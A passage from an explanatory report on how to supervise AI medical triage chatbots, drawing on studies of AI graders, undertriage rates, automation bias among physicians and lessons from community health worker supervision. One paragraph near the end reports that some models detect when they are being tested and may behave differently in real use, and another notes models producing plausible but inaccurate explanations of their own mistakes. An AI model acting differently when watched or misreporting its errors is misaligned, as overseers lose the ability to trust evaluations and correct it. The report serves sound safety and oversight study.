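Afrasyab's study shows how much safety results can depend on the choice of grader. Two AI models graded answers for overconfident medical advice given on too little information. In one sample, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano flagged all six answers that most of the physicians considered unsafe, but it also flagged 45% of the safe ones. Of 3,534 answers that both models graded, GPT-5.4-nano alone flagged 1,147 as unsafe, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 alone flagged 15. Physicians agreed with Claude's grades on all 46 disputed answers they could judge. A cautious instruction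 to the AI under test reduced unsafe answers by 24.7 points under GPT-5.4-nano's grading and 13.1 points under Claude's.

Graders also need to see the evidence. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) planted errors such as tenfold overdoses and skipped blood tests in the work of AI systems that handle patient records. Graders that saw only the final answer could not tell the faulty cases from the correct ones, and flagged 56% of the correct ones. Graders that saw the full record of actions and data detected most of the errors and flagged only 6% to 8% of the correct cases. Graders combined with a rule-based program detected 97% of the errors, though that figure may be too high because Ghafouri had also used a rule-based program to select the correct cases.

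Missing information is harder to detect than false information. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared clinical notes with copies that each contained one error. When the error was an added or altered fact, graders scored the flawed copy lower 79% to 94% of the time. When a fact was missing, they scored it lower only 50% to 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Having the grader list the facts from the consultation and look for each one in the note helped, but the best method still detected only 37% of the notes with omissions.

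In triage, an AI might dangerously omit a question, such as whether an infant can drink. A list of danger signs gives the grader specific signs to look for. Narrow questions can work much better than general ones. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), a model graded 65 mental health replies that already contained a crisis resource, such as a helpline, and marked 55 of them as needing one. When the researchers asked the same model only to report what each reply contained, it found the resource in 54 of those 55. However, their method of extracting facts and applying clinicians' rules to them produced more false crisis alarms than the ordinary grader, 48.1% compared with 28.4%.

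On this evidence, AI graders are good enough to choose which chats physicians read, but not to replace the physicians. Suppose 1% of the million chats contain unsafe advice, and the grader catches 85% of these and wrongly flags 7% of the safe ones. It would flag 77,800 chats, of which 8,500 are unsafe. A physician who reads 1,000 flagged chats would find about 109 unsafe ones, compared with about 10 in 1,000 random chats. The grader would miss the other 1,500 unsafe chats, so physicians should also keep reading random chats.

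Managers should not treat the number of flags as a measure of safety. If the grader wrongly flagged 6% of safe chats, the same 77,800 flags would mean that 2.3% of chats were unsafe, more than twice the share at a 7% error rate. The service should choose a grader from a different company than the triage model's, since Li and colleagues warn that related models may share blind spots.

### Checks on the reviewers

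Human reviewers can also be unreliable. One of the three physicians in Afrasyab's study rated 5.8% of answers unsafe in one batch and 87.8% in another, and gave almost identical reasons for 79 of the 90 answers in the second. Afrasyab excluded that batch. A service that relied on this physician alone might have concluded that its AI had become dangerous.

SECAmb's levelling sessions and checks on its auditors help protect against this, and the pooled trials of Rowe and colleagues gave some support for supervising the supervisors. The AI service could have a second physician read 10% of the audited chats without seeing the first physician's verdict.

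Training reviewers to be equally strict may not achieve much more. In Borgohain and Mariathas's data, consistent differences in strictness between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their gradings. Most disagreement depended on the case. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Giving reviewers the whole chat and the patient's record should therefore help, but only a little, because missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

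Agreement between reviewers also does not prove that they are paying attention, because two people who approve everything agree perfectly. Managers could test attention by giving each reviewer 20 chats a month with planted errors, as Ghafouri did with AI graders, and requiring them to catch at least 16. A reviewer who normally catches 90% of errors would pass 96% of the time, and one who catches 60% would pass 5% of the time. Under prior review, the software must keep the planted advice from reaching a patient.

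### The design for a million chats a month

With the middle escalation threshold and 12 reviewers who share the audits, the whole design would require the following work in a month when the model changes:

| Task | Cases | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse calls to flagged patients | 108,500 | 18,083 |
| Calls to patients who have not confirmed their arrival | 6,000 | 500 |
| Random audit | 3,000 | 250 |
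| Audit of 50 patient groups | 1,500 | 125 |
| Audit of chats flagged by the AI grader | 3,000 | 250 |
| Audit of patients advised to wait who were in hospital within a day | 3,000 | 250 |
| Review of a new model version | 1,500 | 133 |
| Second readings and planted errors | 1,290 | 108 |

The total is about 19,700 hours, or 123 full-time staff, most of them nurses. Reviewing every chat in advance would take 625 to 1,250 physicians at the speeds estimated from Google's trial. Auditing, version testing and checks on reviewers together take about seven people, so cutting audits would save very little money. Raising the AI's specificity from 90% to 95% without missing more emergencies would avoid 49,500 nurse calls a month, or the work of about 52 nurses.

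## Where AI differs from a supervised health worker

The rules in this design come mostly from systems that supervise people, who can look at a patient, learn from a supervisor's visit and lose their jobs. An AI chatbot differs in all three respects, which makes some of the rules less effective, but it is easier to supervise than a health worker in other ways.

### Advice without an examination

A CHW has to examine the child to find four of the eleven danger signs in WHO's booklet, including chest indrawing, and to get the breath count that determined Carlos's treatment. A chatbot has only what the parent types, so a rule to refer every child with a danger sign works only if the parent notices the sign and mentions it.

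*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial, led from Oxford, of how well ordinary people get medical help from a chatbot. Each of the 1,298 participants, all UK adults, read one or two of ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the illnesses they had considered. Three groups used an LLM, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

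The researchers also gave the complete scenarios directly to the models:

| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Mentioned a relevant condition when chatting with a participant | Chose the right level of care, given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used these models did much worse than the models alone, naming a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases and choosing the right level of care in at most 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

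Participants often gave the models incomplete information and had trouble telling which of the models' suggestions were correct. In 16 of 30 chats that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out relevant information, and only seven of those 16 added more symptoms later. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per chat, about a third of them correct, and participants were only slightly better than chance at picking the correct ones. The models' advice was also inconsistent. When two participants described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, one got advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

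The participants were not ill or frightened, and the models date from 2024. Newer models have more medical knowledge, but they can still use only the symptoms that users type, either unprompted or in answer to a question. CHWs have the same problem with caregivers, which is why the algorithm requires them to ask about every item.

A similar approach helps chatbots. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of Google's Fitbit app to five versions of a chatbot based on the company's Gemini model. One version let the user lead the conversation, two used the standard questions doctors learn for taking a patient's history, and two chose their own questions. The four that interviewed the user were on average about 28% more accurate than the user-led one, judged by whether their five suggested diagnoses included the one the user reported getting from a clinician.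 Accuracy was 77.5% with standard questions and 72.1% with the chatbot's own, a difference that could be due to chance. A triage service could therefore use standard questions, which are easier to audit, with no clear loss of accuracy.

This result is about diagnosis, not triage. A mother can't tell from a list of five illnesses that includes pneumonia whether to leave for the hospital tonight. Only 1,228 of the users (9%) reported a clinician's diagnosis, so nobody knows how accurate the chatbot was for the rest. The chatbot's lists were more accurate than those of physicians who read the same transcripts, but the physicians could not examine or question the patients.

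A chatbot service could imitate the CHW's three-day follow-up by messaging the parent to ask how the child is. But a parent who missed chest indrawing on Monday may well miss it again on Thursday, whereas a CHW would check for it.

### Emergencies that do not look like emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health service, in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it with 60 written cases, each in 16 variants. For each variant, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of care: staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or going to an emergency department now. In clear emergencies, it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 33 of 64 answers (52%).

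The 52% comes from 64 answers about only two illnesses, so it does not mean that ChatGPT Health misses half of all emergencies. One illness was an asthma attack in a man whose inhaler had stopped helping, which accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The other was diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood of people who lack insulin. In an additional test with stroke, meningitis, a severe allergic reaction and a torn aorta, ChatGPT Health did not undertriage in any of its 128 answers.

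The asthma and diabetes cases were dangerous because they were likely to get worse. In one answer about the asthma attack, ChatGPT Health called the man's raised carbon dioxide an early warning sign but then played it down, partly because he could still speak in full sentences.

Adding laboratory results and vital signs raised overall accuracy from 55% to 78%, largely by reducing overtriage of minor problems, but did not clearly reduce undertriage in emergencies. In those cases, 56% of answers were undertriage with the measurements and 47% without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

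According to Advisory Board (2026), a health care research firm, OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect normal use, in which people ask follow-up questions and give more context. The criticism is fair, since the test banned questions. But Bean and colleagues let participants send as many messages as they liked, and important information still went missing, though their study used older models.

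Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, ran the same 60 cases through six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They varied the wording of the case and the form of the answer. For a more recent test, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, put 150 questions about breathing and lung problems to three chatbots in July 2026. Fifty of the questions called for immediate emergency care. The results for emergencies were:

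| Test | Model and format | Emergency answers | Undertriaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | ChatGPT Health, one of four letters | 64 | 52% |
| Fraile Navarro and colleagues | Six newer models, same prompt | 48 | 17% |
| Fraile Navarro and colleagues | Same models, patient's wording, free answer | 48 | 50% |
| Fraile Navarro and colleagues | Same models, patient's wording, one of four letters | 48 | 21% |
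| Xiao and colleagues | ChatGPT-5.5, free answer | 50 | 8% |
| Xiao and colleagues | Gemini 3.5 Flash, free answer | 50 | 16% |
| Xiao and colleagues | Grok 4.1, free answer | 50 | 22% |

Every free answer counted in the 50% undertriage rate recommended care on the same day. The scale had no level between "within 24 to 48 hours" and "now", so the graders chose the less urgent one. Many answers also told the patient to go to an emergency department if a certain sign appeared. Much of the error rate therefore depends on how researchers ask and score the question. Still, a man with a worsening asthma attack who is told in the evening to see a doctor that day may wait too long.

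An AI triage service should therefore test its model in the same format patients use and plan for missed emergencies. ChatGPT-5.5 did best in the July test, but its 8% is higher than the 5% miss rate assumed for the middle escalation threshold in the design for a million chats. At 8%, the service would miss 800 of its 10,000 monthly emergencies instead of 500. The comparison is rough because Xiao and colleagues chose questions to compare the models under stress, not to match what patients usually ask.

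### One error, many patients

A CHW who has learned the wrong threshold for fast breathing endangers only the children she sees, but an error in a widely used model can affect people everywhere. About 40 million US adults use ChatGPT for health advice each day, according to OpenAI figures cited in Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*. If the model gave dangerous advice in a situation that one in 10,000 of them described, it would do so 4,000 times a day, while a CHW who sees 50 sick children a year would meet that situation about once in 200 years.

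Second opinions are also less useful when they come from copies of one model, because the copies tend to make the same mistakes. ASHABot's voting system helps only if the nurse-midwives make different mistakes from one another. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, gave 45 real cases to 22 versions of ChatGPT, ten times each. Each version's most common answer to a case was no more accurate than a single answer. A second opinion from another company's model might help more, if the two models make different mistakes.

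The same study shows how much advice can change from one version to another. Newer versions were not more accurate overall, but they made different errors. Two of the versions gave these results:

| Version | Correct | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high, tested April 2025 | 310 of 450 | 96 | 44 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, tested January 2026 | 233 of 450 | 216 | 1 |

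A service that switched from the first to the second would almost eliminate undertriage but more than double overtriage, and its nurses would have far more patients to phone. The next switch could reverse these changes. GPT-5 missed an emergency in 2 of 20 attempts without reasoning and 3 of 20 with it. Every other version, older or newer, caught the emergencies every time. But only two of the 45 cases were emergencies, so the study provides little evidence about which version is safest.

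Changes like these undermine reducing supervision as a worker builds a good record. SECAmb can move a 111 handler to lighter audit because the same person will take next month's calls. A service whose contract fixes the model version can restart supervision with each new version, but members of the public have no such contract. Even Xiao and colleagues could confirm only the model name on the screen, because a company can change the underlying version or its hidden instructions without users noticing.

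England uses an incident log and trial releases to deal with shared errors of this kind in NHS Pathways, and AI developers could copy both. But an LLM has no list of written rules in which staff can look up the faulty step, so they would find it harder to confirm they had removed the cause of an error.

### Feedback and joint problem-solving

A supervisor who sees a nurse miscount a child's breaths can correct her on the spot, and she may do better with the next child. Correcting a chatbot affects the rest of that conversation, and perhaps later ones with the same user if the product has memory. Other users get the same advice as before until the developer changes the model or the service changes the chatbot's instructions or reference documents.

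Replacing the health worker with an AI weakens joint problem-solving the most. This was the feature associated with the largest extra gains from supervision in the trials pooled by Rowe and colleagues. It works partly because the worker knows things that the supervisor doesn't, such as which families can't pay for transport or when the clinic ran out of zinc. A model can generate plausible reasons why patients ignore its advice, but it has no first-hand knowledge of them. It can also generate a plausible explanation of its own mistake that has little to do with the real cause.

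The people around the AI can do some of this work. Nurses who phone flagged patients could meet each month with the auditors and the developer's staff to review missed emergencies and decide what to change, much as NHS England did after William Mead's death. Human health workers do not always improve with supervision either. The weak performers in Benin did not improve significantly during a year with extra supervision.

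A correction may not work as intended, however. ChatGPT Health can show a banner linking to a suicide crisis line. In one of Ramaswamy and colleagues' cases, a man had suicidal thoughts and a method in mind. The banner appeared in all 16 variants that described only his symptoms and in none of the 16 that added normal laboratory results, though the danger was the same. In a wider test of 14 written cases of suicidal thoughts, only four triggered the banner, and it appeared more reliably for a patient who had no method in mind than for patients who did. Anyone who adds such a safeguard should test it on many versions of the same case, including versions with added details that shouldn't matter.

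### Physicians who accept wrong advice

Prior review protects patients only if the reviewer notices when the AI is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan, from June to August 2025, that tested whether physicians notice. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, according to NEJM Clinician. They worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o, which about 70% did. One group got error-free suggestions. For the other, the researchers inserted serious errors into the suggestions, in three of the six cases according to Patel, who writes a newsletter on medical AI.

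The physicians with the faulty suggestions scored 73.3% for diagnostic accuracy, and the others scored 84.9%. Patel reports a 14-point reduction, but the raw difference is 11.6 points, so the larger figure may include a statistical adjustment. If the whole difference came from the three faulty cases, the physicians' scores on those cases were about 23 points lower.

The trial had no group without AI, so correct suggestions may have helped the control group and accounted for part of the gap. It was also small and involved no real patients. But reviewers in practice may be less alert than these physicians, who got bad advice in half of their cases.

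The findings from Penda's clinics in Kenya support this, since harmful advice often ended up in officers' final notes, although officers also ignored many good alerts. A nurse who supervises CHWs can make similar mistakes, but she learns which workers are weak and what they find difficult, whereas an LLM writes just as fluently when it is wrong.

A CHW might phone her supervisor when she feels unsure, but an AI's confidence ratings may not show reviewers which answers need checking. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots judged the urgency of 112 written cases and rated their own confidence. Of 1,665 ratings, 95.6% were high, including those for all 23 emergencies that the chatbots undertriaged. A reviewer with little time who read only the 73 or so answers with lower confidence would have caught none of those 23 errors.

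Reviewers could write down their own opinion before they see the AI's, but this may not be enough. The extension workers in Abaluck and colleagues' Nigerian study drafted a plan first and still could barely tell which of the AI's recommendations would bring their plan closer to the physician's. The design for a million chats therefore needs both its planted errors, which test reviewers' attention, and its fixed list of danger signs, which doesn't depend on that attention.

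### Who answers for the advice

Families usually know their CHW and can complain to her directly, and her employer can dismiss her. The threat of dismissal matters even if managers seldom carry it out. Philani's supervisors in South Africa had to work without that threat.

A health service can stop using a model, but that is a much bigger step than dismissing a worker. Dismissing one Lady Health Worker in Pakistan leaves about 1,000 people needing a replacement, while withdrawing a triage service's only model cuts off every user on the same day. Managers will therefore be tempted to keep a flawed model running. Legal responsibility can also be unclear, as in Utah, where a physician's name appears on prescription renewals that perhaps no physician has read.

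A service can reduce the problem by giving a named clinician the power to shut off the model for one group of patients, such as infants, and by keeping enough staff or an older version of the model ready to take over.

Companies offer public chatbots directly to patients, with no health service in between. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that such products may need a safety evaluation before sale, as medical devices do. That would give a regulator some control over the launch, but somebody would still have to supervise the advice as the model changed.

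### What makes an AI easier to audit

A chatbot service can keep a complete record of every conversation, while a CHW's form contains only what she chose to write down. Workers also sometimes hide what they don't know, as the Indian nurse-midwives did when they ignored questions they could not answer. But a chat log doesn't show what the patient left out. Bean and colleagues could identify the missing symptoms only because they had written the scenarios.

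Auditors can also replay a case with one detail changed. Ramaswamy and colleagues varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether friends or relatives played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, the share of answers with a changed triage level rose from 3% to 13% when friends or relatives played down the symptoms. The researchers found no significant effect of race, but their results are compatible with an undertriage rate for Black patients from 8 percentage points lower to 14 percentage points higher than for white patients.

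An AI can be tested on the same patient case 16 times, but a nurse would notice the repetition. The undercover visits in Benin, which came closest to this method, cost about $70 each, so 960 of them would cost about $67,200. Penda paid $0.04 per patient in model fees. At that rate, 960 AI consultations would cost about $38, not counting the physicians who write the cases and judge the answers.

A model can give different answers to the same question, so auditors should replay each case several times. A single correct answer to a case of meningitis doesn't prove that the next patient with meningitis will get the same advice. When Xiao and colleagues asked each question twice, ChatGPT-5.5 gave consistent clinical advice for 94% of questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash for 89% and Grok 4.1 for 85%. In Kopka and colleagues' study, o4-mini-high got 20 of the 45 cases right in some attempts and wrong in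 others.

Some recent models can detect signs that they are being tested, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). They may therefore behave differently in everyday use, as the nurses in Benin did, so auditors should compare the results of staged cases with logs of real conversations.

An AI also doesn't tire. A 111 call handler may be less careful at the end of a night shift, and an auditor who hears three of her calls a month may never find out. The quality of an AI's advice depends less on the time of day than on the kind of patient, so auditors can concentrate on the groups at greatest risk.

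Finally, a service can correct every copy of a model at once. To get 5,000 call handlers to ask a new question about infants, managers have to teach each of them and then check that they ask it. With an AI, staff can change the instructions, test them on past emergencies to see whether the advice has improved and whether it has become worse elsewhere, and release the change to everyone the same day. If the change causes new errors, they can restore the previous version just as quickly.
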